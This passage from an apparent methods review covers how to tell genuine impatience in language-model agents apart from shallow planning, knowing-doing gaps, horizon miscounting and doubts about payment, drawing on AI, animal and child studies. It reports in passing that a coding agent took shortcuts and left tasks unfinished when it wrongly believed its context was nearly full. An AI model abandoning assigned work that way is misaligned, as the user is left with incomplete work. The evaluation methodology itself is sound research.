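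Chen and colleagues then asked which parts of the tree predicted the move the model played. They scored every board position with the same formula, based on how many pieces each side had lined up, and varied only how the scores combined. One version carried the scores at the end of each line of play back to the present move. A second used only the score of the position immediately after each candidate move. The second version predicted the moves better for every model they could fit. When the two versions disagreed, the second alone was right 1,236 times and the first alone 512 times. Deleting paragraphs from the reasoning also suggested that choices depended mainly on the shallow part of the tree.

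A third version mixed the two, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

value = (1 − w) × score of this position + w × value of the best continuation

A low w in this setting reflects unused lookahead, because the players' only stated aim was to win and no move offered a sooner, smaller payoff. The paper calls the equation the discount model, and w does look like a discount factor. If an experimenter fitted the same equation to a task with payoffs at specified times, a low w could mean either impatience or the habit that Chen and colleagues found, and the experimenter could not tell which from w alone.

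### Showing the consequences

The most direct way to rule out weak lookahead is to tell the agent where each first move leads, so that it doesn't need to look ahead. In the rooms task, the experimenter can describe the two options as "pick up the tokens: 10 today, then the task ends" and "walk on: nothing for two steps, then 16 tokens." The patient agent with a lookahead depth of 2 now waits for the 16 tokens. The agent with a discount factor of 0.8 still takes the 10, because the descriptions give it no new information.

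The description should list each payoff with its date, use the same wording for both options, and put the options in random order. It should leave out totals, because an agent without firm preferences may take a line like "total: 16" as a hint that the total is what matters and choose accordingly.

The experimenter can instead give the agent a simulator for trying out sequences of moves before committing to one. This is closer to how agents work in practice, but an agent may not use the simulator, or may stop after two moves, so the experimenter should record every simulated sequence. If an agent took the 10 without simulating the third room, the simulator didn't remove its lookahead limit, and the choice gives no new evidence about its patience.

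Wang and colleagues ran something close to this test on the question-answering graphs described earlier. To measure how often a short-sighted choice leads an agent astray, they identified "myopic traps" in the graphs. For each question, they listed every possible first move and worked out its immediate score, whether the correct answer was still reachable afterward, and how long the remaining path was. A move counted as a trap if it ranked near the top by immediate score but cut off the answer, or left a much longer path to it than another move did. They also required at least one other first move to leave the answer reachable, so that no question was impossible. They used only the graphs to define the traps, not any agent's behavior, so the traps can't simply be the moves that one model happened to get wrong.

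They compared four ways of choosing a move. The single-step procedure picks the move with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps the eight best partial paths, still ranked by the scores collected so far. Lookahead simulates two steps. FLARE, their own method, runs sixteen simulations of up to three steps each, has a language model judge each whole path, and uses those judgments to choose the first move. It makes only that move, then plans again.

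| Procedure | Chose a trap first | Recovered after first error | Average step of first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 5.4% | 1.6 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 2.0 |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 2.8 |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 3.2 |

*Results from Wang and colleagues, combined across three sets of questions.*

Beam search considered more paths than the single-step procedure but fell into more traps, so considering more paths does not make up for failing to look further ahead. The agent rarely recovered from a trap under any procedure. When Wang and colleagues forced the agent into a trap, all the procedures they compared failed, whereas forcing a correct start had removed the difference between them, so most of the damage happens at the first move.

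Better lookahead also made up for a weaker model. In one agent framework, on the hardest-hit set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE answered 58.1% correctly, while the much stronger GPT-4o, choosing one step at a time, answered 58.2% correctly. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, FLARE raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. The failures that remained under FLARE were more often loops and early stops. In a waiting task, an early stop could easily be mistaken for impatience, even though the agent has only lost track of what it was doing.

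These results show how much one-step choice lowers performance, but not how far ahead a model looks by default, because the experimenters' code imposed each procedure. The models are also from the Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o generation, which is now old.

A bad first move on these graphs looks relevant but doesn't deliver the answer any sooner, so impatience is a poor explanation for choosing it. Patience experiments could copy this feature. If the trap is a pile of 10 tokens, it attracts both impatient and short-sighted agents. An experimenter can avoid this by making both routes deliver their tokens at the same time. For example, two corridors might each have two empty rooms, followed by 16 tokens in one corridor and 4 in the other, and the door to the 4-token corridor might be marked "treasury". Any agent that cares about later tokens at all should prefer the 16, however heavily it discounts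 them, so choosing the treasury door is a planning error or a failure to act on the plan.

### Knowing the answer and not acting on it

An agent may work out the best action and then do something else. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured this "knowing-doing gap" in bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons without knowing each button's average reward. Trying a new button may reduce the immediate reward but provides information for later choices. Pressing the best button found so far is the short-sighted, or greedy, choice.

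Schmied and colleagues tested the model Gemma2 27B on a standard method called UCB, which adds a bonus to the average payoff of buttons the agent has rarely tried. They asked the model to write out the method, calculate a score for every button and press the one with the highest score. Over 64 problems of 50 steps each, the calculation identified the right button in 87% of cases. When the calculation was right, the model still made the greedy choice 58% of the time and pressed the button with the highest score only 21% of the time. The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is large with either figure.

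The model seems to have failed here to act on its own conclusion. The right answer was already in its text when it acted, so inability to work out the answer doesn't explain the error. Preference is not a natural explanation either, because the prompt told the model to maximize total reward and act on its calculation, and the model never argued for a different goal in its reasoning. A strong attraction to sure rewards could in principle have overridden the instruction, but some errors reported in the same paper didn't involve reward. When one button appeared many times in the history, the small Gemma2 2B pressed the most frequent button in 96% of cases, even if its reward was low. The 27B model did so in 14%.

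This kind of copying could distort the results of a waiting task in either direction. After ten waits, the history is full of the word "wait", so a model that repeats common actions will appear more patient the longer the task goes on. Starting the agent at a late step with a short or mixed history would reveal this effect.

An experimenter can test for a knowing-doing gap by asking the agent, just before it acts, which option it prefers given everything it has worked out. A discounter says it prefers the 10 tokens and takes them, whereas an agent with the gap says it prefers to wait but takes the 10 anyway. The question has to be about preference, because a discounter asked which option brings the larger total could correctly answer that waiting does. Stated preferences are unstable, so the experimenter should look for a consistent mismatch over many runs.

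The gap also complicates the shown-consequences test. An agent that ignores its own conclusions may ignore a display too, and will then look very impatient, because neither a larger payoff nor a clearer description changes its choice. An agent may also pass the test for the wrong reason. When Schmied and colleagues had the agent try every button once at the start, Gemma2 27B performed nearly as well as UCB. They conclude that models choose well once they have enough information. But after every button has been tried, the greedy choice is usually a good one, so the model now benefits from the habit that hurt it before. In the rooms task, an agent that always picks the option with the biggest number beside it would wait for the 16 tokens without weighing anything. The experimenter can detect this by including a route with 16 tokens and an entry fee of 8. Any agent that understands the fee would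 prefer the 10 tokens, because the route nets only 8.

Gemma2 models are small by current standards, and Schmied and colleagues say that larger models need separate study. The 21% figure is therefore a poor guide to how a recent agent would behave, though the same method would work on one.

### Predicting the score from component skills

The knowing-doing experiment needs a task with a known formula for the right answer. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, offer a more general approach. They test each skill that a task requires on its own, predict how well an agent with those skills would do if it used them fully, and compare the prediction with the agent's actual result:

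goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

Here "random" is the average result of acting at random. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its skills allow, even if it did badly in absolute terms.

In their simplest task, an agent measures blocks with a noisy ruler and builds the tallest possible tower from two of them. In a separate task, the agent only has to report the height of one block, which shows how large its errors are when it concentrates on measuring. The researchers add errors of that size to the true heights, pick the two blocks that look tallest, and repeat this 10,000 times to predict how tall the agent's towers should be. If random towers average 15 cm, the prediction is 17 cm, and the agent's towers average 16 cm, the agent scores 0.5.

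Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job, and context length did not explain the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but they remained well below the level predicted from its skills.

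A low score rules out weak lookahead only if the agent can see how the parts fit together. Everitt and colleagues state this condition. They checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although three of the four tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. For the rooms task, the component tests would include reading out what lies three rooms ahead, comparing two payoffs with given dates, and walking a given route. The first matters most because it tests the lookahead itself.

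A low score doesn't rule out a preference either. Measuring uses up steps now to build a taller tower later, so an agent that measures too little may be impatient. It may also have learned in training to keep its output short, which Everitt and colleagues mention as a possible competing goal. The method can show that an agent had the skills and didn't fully use them, but explaining why requires other evidence, such as whether the shortfall disappears when measuring takes no extra steps.

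### Short horizons as a response to a poor model

A short horizon, treated so far as a defect, can be a sensible choice. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza et al., 2015) studies planners that have to learn from limited data where each action leads. It distinguishes the discount factor that defines the planner's goal, δ, from the one the planner uses in its calculations, g. A planner with an inaccurate model of its environment often does better, by the standard of its own goal, with g lower than δ than with g equal to δ.

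They generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, set δ at 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. The best g averaged somewhere between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose as the planner got more data. An observer who saw only the planner's choices might conclude that it cared little about the future, even though its goal gave almost full weight to the next step's reward.

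The explanation is a form of overfitting, in which a method mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. With g at 0, the planner just picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors about where actions lead can't affect it. As g rises, more and more policies could come out as the best one, depending on what the planner believes about the environment. With ten states and two actions, there are eventually at least 256 of them, and small errors in the data can make a bad one look best. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the planner's loss is at most

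R × (δ − g) / [(1 − δ)(1 − g)] + 2R × E / (1 − g)²

where R is the largest possible reward and E measures sampling error. The first part is the cost of planning with the wrong discount factor, and vanishes when g equals δ. The second is the cost of trusting a flawed picture of the environment. With δ at 0.99, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the multiplier of R in the first part from 98 to 90, but raises the multiplier of E × R in the second from 8 to 200. More data shrinks E, which makes a longer horizon worthwhile.

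The same pattern appeared when the planner had an accurate simulator but could run it only a limited number of times. In RockSample, a standard planning problem, an intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth grew as the number of simulated runs increased from 5,000 to 100,000.

The payoff-size test detects lookahead that stops at a fixed depth, but not lookahead that fades with distance. Suppose a perfectly patient agent distrusts its map of the rooms and plans with g = 0.8. Its calculations then match the impatient agent's, so it switches at the same payoff.

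Better information can separate these two agents. Given a simulator it has reason to trust, the cautious agent can safely plan with a higher g, so it should wait for the 16 tokens, while the impatient agent should still take the 10. A useful variation keeps the payoffs fixed and changes only the map's reliability, for instance by telling the agent that one door in five leads somewhere unexpected. The experimenter would have to account for the real risk of getting lost, since even a perfect planner should wait less often when doors are unreliable.

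Jiang and colleagues set g themselves, so their result doesn't establish that language-model agents shorten their horizons when they are unsure. If an agent does, urging it to look further ahead could make its decisions worse until it has a more accurate model of its environment.

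## Testing for miscounted horizons and doubts about later payment

A patient agent that can plan far ahead may still take 10 tokens now over 16 later if it wrongly believes that the task will end before the 16 arrive. It may make the same choice if it knows exactly how many steps remain but wrongly doubts that anyone will pay. An experimenter can correct a miscount by showing the agent the number of steps left. Doubt about payment is harder to detect, because a steady doubt affects choices exactly as a discount factor does.

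### Correcting the count and moving the end

Suppose the 16 tokens arrive in three steps, at the end of the task, but the agent believes only two steps remain. The simplest test is to put a counter in every message, such as "3 steps remain". The agent then sees that the payment will come in time, so it waits. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 still takes the 10 tokens, and so does a patient agent whose lookahead stops at two steps.

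*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a counter of this kind for agents with a limited number of tool calls. At every step, it adds each tool's used and remaining budget to the agent's context. It also gives advice at the start on how to use the tools at different budget levels. A patience experiment should keep the numbers but drop the advice, because it would influence the choice the experimenter wants to measure.

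An agent may have all the facts it needs and still not work out how many steps are left. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) varies its prompt in a way that can reveal this. One version states how many tool calls remain. Another gives only the price of a call, the total budget of $10,000 and the number of calls so far, so the model has to do the arithmetic. The token task could likewise use one prompt with "3 steps remain" and another with "the task has 40 steps" and a history of 37 completed steps. An agent that waits only in the first version had the information it needed in the second but didn't use it.

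The experimenter can also move the announced end of the task while keeping the payment three steps away. An agent that always counts one step too few takes the 10 when told that three steps remain, but waits when told that four remain. Neither the discounter nor the shallow planner has a reason to change its choice. The extra steps should follow both options, because if taking the 10 ended the task immediately, an agent that dislikes long tasks would have another reason to take it.

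The software company Cognition came across a version of this test by accident. Its *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model behind its coding agent took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it believed its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, was nearly full. The model consistently underestimated how much room it had left. Cognition then enabled a window of one million tokens but capped actual use at 200,000, so the limit appeared farther away, and the model behaved normally. An observer could easily have mistaken the earlier shortcuts for a preference for finishing quickly. Cognition gives no figures, and the model is now a year old.

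Comparing an agent's choices near the end of a task with its earlier choices can show where it thinks the end is. Suppose at each step of a 12-step task, the agent may keep 10 tokens or invest them and receive 30 tokens three steps later. The last investment that pays off is at step 9. An agent that invests up to step 7 and then stops is acting as if the task ended at step 10. A constant discount factor can't explain this, because an agent that finds the investment worthwhile at step 7 should also find it worthwhile at step 8.

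Research on repeated games uses a similar comparison. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) pools 7,668 sequences of a ten-round cooperation game across 25 models, and subtracts each model's cooperation rate in round 9 from its rate in round 10. Nobody can punish a player for defecting (refusing to cooperate) in the last round, so a sharp drop suggests that the model tracked when the game would end. The absence of a drop is less informative. Some models still cooperated more than half the time in round 10, and they may have miscounted the rounds or favored cooperation anyway.

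These comparisons require the agent to know when the task ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its earlier version on this point. The earlier version scored models against the best strategy for a game with a known final round, but the prompts gave only the current round number, not when the game would end. The models' steady cooperation through round 15 was therefore not the mistake it had seemed.

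An agent that isn't told the horizon has to guess it, so leaving it out doesn't make a task neutral. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) finds that agents without this information act as if they were switching at random between short-sighted and long-term play, and that the pattern depends heavily on the model. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) ends every game within ten periods but tells agents only that the number of periods is unknown. The limit keeps the games comparable in length, but two models could still behave differently because they guess different endings.

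### How well language models track turns, time and budgets

Language models seem to handle a limit on turns much better than a limit on time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words per minute. Some agents learned the limit only at the start, while others also saw the remaining time at every turn. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) without the countdown and in 97 of 300 (32%) with it. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a time limit, it reached a deal in 98–100% of negotiations.

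The first offers were about equally good with and without the countdown, but agents with it accepted offers much more often. Agents without it kept bargaining until time ran out, which an observer might have mistaken for patience. Misjudging the horizon can therefore bias a measure of patience in either direction.

A counter may also change behavior for reasons other than the information it contains. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a line urging the agents to act because the deadline was approaching, the agents closed more deals than with the countdown. Repeating the original time limit at every turn helped a little. In that batch, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 2.3% of deals with no reminder, 6.7% with the repeated limit and 23.0% with a countdown. The token task needs a similar control, in which every message repeats the total number of steps but not how many remain.

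Models are also poor at estimating how long their own work takes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to predict this for 68 tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models tended to guess too low, and their guesses did not correlate significantly with the actual times. In six longer tasks with tools, estimates made beforehand were off by a factor of five to ten, and GPT-4o afterward claimed "30 seconds" for work that had taken ten minutes. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they often ignored the time that passed between messages when deciding whether to use a tool. Experimenters should state delays in steps where possible, because an agent that expects a ten-second wait to last a minute may refuse it without being impatient.

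*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimated their remaining budget needs on puzzles, web search, software repair and warehouse management. At each turn, a model had to give a range for the tokens, money or other resources it still needed to finish, or declare the task impossible. The ranges were too low more often than too high for all 20 combinations of model and task. They contained the true figure between 0% and 50% of the time, even though the models could give wide ranges. In runs that failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

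Lin and colleagues measured how much a model thinks it needs, while Cognition observed how much a model thinks it has. An agent that underestimates the steps needed to reach a later payoff will be too willing to try for it and so seem patient, but one that underestimates the steps available will give up early and seem impatient. An experiment in which the agent has to work toward the later payoff should test both beliefs.

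Few studies examine simple turn-counting errors, and the nearest evidence comes from tasks in which a model must track changes. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B seven changes to track over 16 turns. The model committed violations in 28.5% of eligible attempts when it answered directly and in 4.6% when it reasoned first. In 100-turn tasks, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns when the model worked from the full conversation, but not when it worked from a verified summary of the current state. As the model's answers became less accurate, they stayed almost as coherent and became more stable, so an experimenter can't rely on incoherent or unstable answers to show that an agent has lost track.

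### Asking the agent without disturbing the run

The most direct test is to ask the agent, just before it acts, how many steps remain. If it answers "two" when three remain and then takes the 10, a miscount is a good explanation. If it answers "three" and still takes the 10, the experimenter needs another explanation.

The objection is that the question changes the behavior it is meant to explain. An agent that would have acted without counting now has to count, and may also conclude that the number of steps matters. Sehgal and colleagues found large effects of this kind when they told agents to estimate, before each action, how much time had passed and how much remained.

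| Model | Limit stated once | Countdown shown | Told to track time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |

*Share of negotiations that ended in a deal, from Sehgal and colleagues.*

The instruction helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, but it slightly hurt GPT-5-mini. When the researchers stopped deducting speaking time, GPT-5-mini reached a deal at least 95% of the time without the instruction, but between 21% and 60% with it. An experimenter who questioned every agent at every step could end up measuring the effect of the questions.

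The remedy is to probe only a random subset of runs. In one run in five, for example, the experimenter picks a random step and asks the agent how many steps remain. The experimenter measures patience only in the other runs. Because the question is assigned at random, comparing choices at the same step in both groups shows how much asking changes them. If 30% of agents wait without the question and 70% wait with it, the agents probably weren't counting until someone asked. Some of the probed runs should instead contain an unrelated question, such as how many tokens the agent holds, to show whether any interruption would have the same effect. With 50 probed and 200 unprobed runs, a difference of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be chance.

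Researchers can also probe a language model without affecting the original run. Lin and colleagues first recorded complete runs without asking anything. They then gave the same model the history up to each turn, with a summary of the resources used so far, and asked for its estimate. For the token task, the summary should leave out the step count, since the answer could be read from it. This method can show what the agent would have answered at every step, but not whether it had any number in mind when it acted. Testing that still requires random probing during live runs.

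### The delay after a reward

Experiments on animals show that a subject can misunderstand a task's timing in a way that looks like impatience. In the usual design, an animal repeatedly chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later. To stop it from choosing the small reward just to reach the next trial sooner, researchers add a delay after the reward so every trial lasts equally long. Choosing the larger reward then always earns more per minute, but only an animal that takes the added delay into account can tell.

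*Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting* (Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden, 2013) examined this problem in monkeys. According to *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, each standard trial lasted six seconds, while in another version both options had the same delay after the reward, between zero and ten seconds. The researchers fitted a model of a monkey that tries to earn as much as possible per unit of time but may misjudge the delay after the reward. In both versions, the model fitted the monkeys' choices best with a delay shorter than the real one.

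Suppose a monkey can have 1 unit of juice after one second or 2 units after five, and each trial lasts six seconds. The large option yields twice as much juice per trial. If the monkey registers only a quarter of the delay after the reward, the small option seems to take 2.25 seconds and the large one 5.25. The small option then seems to yield 0.44 units per second and the large one 0.38, so even a monkey with no preference for sooner rewards chooses the small one.

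Pearson, Hayden and Platt (2010) found that monkeys discounted less when they received explicit information. A later review, *Time discounting and time preference in animals*, concludes that standard tasks may greatly overestimate how much animals discount.

Experiments on rats suggest that this explanation has limits. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019) let eight rats keep pressing a lever that gave less sugar water with each press, or leave for a fresh supply after a travel delay. The rats usually stayed longer than was best. With the total time per press fixed at 15 seconds, moving three of those seconds from after the reward to before it made the rats leave about 2.3 presses earlier. Both discounting and a failure to register the delay after the reward predict this result.

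Kane and colleagues then ran an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. With another eight rats, they lengthened the delay after the reward from 3 to 12 seconds, which should make staying less attractive. The rats left about 1.4 presses earlier. If they had underestimated the delay, they should also have overstayed by more when it was longer, but the researchers detected no such increase. Across all the experiments, a model that discounted short-term and long-term rewards separately fitted best. The samples were small, but the result shows that underestimating the delay can't explain all apparent impatience in animals. It doesn't show that the monkeys had registered the delay.

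A repeated token task has the same problem. If taking 10 tokens brings a new offer at the next step, an agent can collect 30 tokens in the three steps it would spend waiting for 16, so a perfectly patient agent should take the 10. The experimenter can add empty steps so that the next offer comes at the same time after either choice, and should state this explicitly in the prompt, because an agent that overlooks the empty steps will take the 10 and look impatient.

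### Doubt about payment looks exactly like discounting

Kane and colleagues mention in their introduction that an animal maximizing its long-term rewards would discount exponentially if expected rewards disappeared at a constant rate. This follows directly from the arithmetic. Let q be the continuation probability, the chance from one step to the next that the task goes on and later payoffs can still arrive. The chance of reaching a payoff D steps away is then qᴰ. For an agent with discount factor δ that values every token equally, R tokens at that distance are worth

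V = δᴰ × qᴰ × R = (δq)ᴰ × R

A fully patient agent that expects the task to continue with probability 0.8 values 16 tokens at 12.8, 10.24 and 8.19 for delays of one, two and three steps. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 that is certain of payment assigns the same values. The two agree for every R and every D because only the product δq enters the formula. A discount factor of 0.9 with a continuation probability of about 0.89 also gives the same choices. Raising the later payoff, which exposes a shallow planner, does not distinguish these agents, and neither does changing the delay.

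The experimenter has to change the probability of later payment. If the agents are told that payment is certain, the doubtful agent should wait for the 16 tokens, while the discounter should still take the 10. But an agent may ignore the statement, so the experimenter does better to vary the stated probability and see whether the agent's choices change with it.

| Agent | Stated q = 1 | Stated q = 0.9 | Stated q = 0.8 |
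|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 1, believes the statement | 10 | 13.7 | 19.5 |
| Discount factor 0.8, believes the statement | 19.5 | 26.8 | 38.1 |
| Discount factor 1, always assumes q = 0.8 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |

*The payoff after three steps above which each agent waits, against 10 tokens for taking.*

With a stated probability of 1, the discounter and the agent that ignores the statement still behave identically. At 0.9 they behave differently, because only the discounter demands more tokens to compensate for the added risk.

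Language models can respond differently to the same stated risk. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the chance that a repeated game would end. When that chance rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini models returned to cooperation less often after a successful defection (12.8% of the time, down from 20.2%), while OpenAI's models became more forgiving, even though fewer rounds were likely to remain in which forgiveness could benefit them. At 75%, Gemini models always defected. If a model doesn't respond sensibly to stated risks, telling it that payment is certain may not remove its doubts.

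Several experiments compare a fixed ending with a random one. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) does so in the prisoner's dilemma and writes the continuation probability as δ, the usual symbol for a discount factor. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares a game announced as 10 rounds with one that has an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The second game lasts only five rounds on average, so a difference in behavior could come from its shorter expected length as well as from the uncertainty. A 90% chance of continuing would raise the average to 10 rounds.

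Some doubts about payment don't grow steadily with delay. An agent may think there is a 20% chance that the experimenter never pays, however short the wait. It values the 16 tokens at 12.8 at every delay, like an agent that is sure of payment but has a present-bias factor β of 0.8 and no further discounting. Or it may be unsure whether q is 1 or 0.6 and consider both equally likely. Its chance of payment is 80% after one step, 68% after two and about 61% after three. Each extra step reduces that chance by a smaller proportion than the one before, so the agent appears to discount hyperbolically even though it is perfectly patient.

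### Guarantees and broken promises

An agent that distrusts the experimenter may also distrust a statement that payment is certain. If it multiplies every stated probability by 0.8, its choices match the discounter's in every column of the table. The experimenter then has to give it better reason to expect payment, for example by putting the 16 tokens in an account that the agent can inspect but can't use until the third step, or by running practice rounds in which the later payment always arrives. The experimenter can also ask some agents how likely they think payment is, using the same random probing as for the horizon.

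Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, showed how much a record of kept or broken promises can matter. They randomly divided 28 children, aged three to five, into two groups and gave them an art project. A researcher asked each child to wait, first for new art supplies and later for better stickers. She brought them both times for one group, but for the other she came back empty-handed each time, apologized and suggested using the old crayons and the small sticker. She then gave every child the marshmallow test, leaving the room for up to 15 minutes.

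Children in the reliable group waited an average of 12 minutes and 2 seconds, compared with 3 minutes and 2 seconds in the unreliable group. Nine of the 14 children in the reliable group lasted the full 15 minutes, compared with one of 14 in the unreliable group. The researchers found no systematic difference in smiling, fidgeting or apparent contentment to suggest that the broken promises had put children in a bad mood. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was much more patient to begin with, so most of the gap probably reflects what the children expected to happen, though Kidd and colleagues don't claim that self-control is irrelevant.

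Later studies found similar results. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children waited 734 seconds on average in the baseline condition, 535 seconds after failed commitments with negative outcomes and 394 seconds after failed commitments with positive ones. So the effect doesn't seem to require disappointment with the outcome. *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* found that children aged five and six waited longer when a partner promised to wait too than when the partner sounded unsure.

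An experimenter can adapt this design for a language-model agent by adding a short, unrelated task before the token task. The experimenter promises a bonus in the prompt for finishing the added task, then either delivers or withholds it. If agents wait less often when the bonus is withheld than when it is delivered, their willingness to wait depends partly on trust. If they wait more often after receiving the bonus than with no earlier task, they probably had some doubt about payment from the start, and the original experiment counted that doubt as impatience.

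## Stating the objective and checking how the agent reads it

An agent can trust the experimenter, count the steps correctly and see the larger payoff, yet still take 10 tokens now over 16 later because it misunderstood the objective. To check for this, the experimenter can run the same task under two conditions. The open-objective condition lets the agent decide how to weigh sooner and later tokens. The stated-objective condition is identical except for an added rule, such as "Your score is the number of tokens you hold at the end, and a token counts the same whenever you collect it."

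Stating the objective gives the task a right answer, so the agent's errors reflect either its competence or its compliance (whether it follows the instruction). The difference in behavior between the two conditions is evidence about the agent's default preference. The table applies this to the rooms task, where the agent has to follow a list of rooms to find the 16 tokens.

| Agent | Objective open | Objective stated |
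|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 1, plans well | waits | waits |
| Discount factor 0.8 by default, follows the instruction | takes | waits |
| Discount factor 1, lookahead depth 2 | takes | takes |
| Discount factor 0.8, ignores the instruction | takes | takes |

*Choices between 10 tokens now and 16 tokens three rooms ahead, where the stated objective is the total at the end.*

An agent that takes the 10 tokens when the objective is left open, but waits for the 16 when the objective is stated, can evidently plan well enough to find the 16. If it planned equally well in both conditions, weak lookahead can't explain why it took the 10.

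The shallow planner and the disobedient discounter take the 10 both times. The experimenter can show each agent two finished runs, one that ended with 10 tokens and one that ended with 16, and ask which scored higher under the stated rule. This needs no lookahead, so an agent that picks the wrong run has misunderstood the rule. If the agent picks the right run, the experimenter can then describe where each door leads. This should make the shallow planner wait, but not the disobedient discounter. An agent that fails to act on its own conclusions may also still take the 10.

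Real agents are less consistent than this. Suppose an agent waits in 30 of 100 runs when the prompt leaves the objective open and in 90 of 100 when the prompt states it. If the agent valued all tokens equally by default and planned equally well in both conditions, it should have waited in about 90 of the open runs too. The gap is 60 percentage points, give or take 11 for chance. Default discounting would explain the gap, but so would less careful planning in the open condition or a different interpretation of the open prompt.

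### Payment rules in human experiments

The stated-objective condition comes from experimental economics, where researchers wanted to study decisions without guessing what participants cared about. Vernon Smith set out the method in 1976 and called it induced value. The experimenter chooses a formula that converts results in the task into cash, which gives participants a reason to pursue whatever the formula rewards. In one experiment on saving over a lifetime, participants decided how much to consume in each of 25 periods. The experimenters gave them a reason to prefer steady consumption, so any failure to keep it steady was a planning error.

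A payment rule can also induce a discount factor. For a factor of 0.8, the experimenter pays $1 for a token collected immediately, 80 cents for one collected after one step, 64 cents after two steps and about 51 cents after three. Sixteen tokens collected after three steps then earn $8.19, compared with $10 for 10 tokens collected immediately. If the experimenter pays all the cash at the end of the session, the participant's own patience hardly matters. Someone who waits for the 16 tokens either has made a mistake that cost $1.81 or cares about something other than the money.

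Giving the task a 20% chance of ending after each step induces the same discount factor. Expected earnings are the same, but participants who dislike risk may behave differently from those who don't, so behavior under a falling payment is easier to interpret.

Language-model agents aren't paid, so the formula is only an instruction, and models follow such instructions unevenly. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) wrote persona prompts for 24 profiles that differed in how much the agent should care about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They then estimated the agents' priorities from their play in three games about shared resources and risks. The estimates broadly matched the instructions, but more closely for some priorities, models and games than for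 others. Answers to 15 established preference tests did not consistently predict play, so a short quiz before the task doesn't prove that an agent will pursue the stated objective throughout. None of the 24 profiles concerned patience, so it needs a separate check.

Instructions about time can fail badly. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment started at 20 cents and fell by one cent with each question, down to 13. The model had to return only the number of the first question where it would choose to wait. The researchers instructed the model to be future-oriented in some runs and present-oriented in others.

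Mazyaki and colleagues used the answers to calculate a discount factor for the three extra weeks. This factor could differ by at most 0.33 between the two instructions. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that difference, while the factor barely changed for some other models. GPT-4o moved the wrong way, discounting more when told to be future-oriented.

These results don't necessarily mean that GPT-4o preferred to disobey, because "be future-oriented" doesn't define a right answer the way a scoring rule does. The answer format may also have caused errors, since a more patient agent had to give a lower question number. A model that associated the future with higher numbers would have answered backwards. This second explanation is a guess, but asking the eight questions separately would test it.

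### The same choice with and without an interest rate

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) used the paired design with a precise rule. They asked 16 language models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The larger sum ranged from $100.10 to $105 at one month and from $111 to $250 at five years. Each model answered every question 20 times, with the order of the options reversed half the time, for 4,800 answers in total. The prompt instructed the models to reason before choosing but gave no guidance on how to weigh money now against money later.

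Fish and colleagues summarized the answers as an annual interest rate. With continuous compounding, a person with rate r is indifferent between $100 now and X dollars in T years when

X = 100 × e^(rT)

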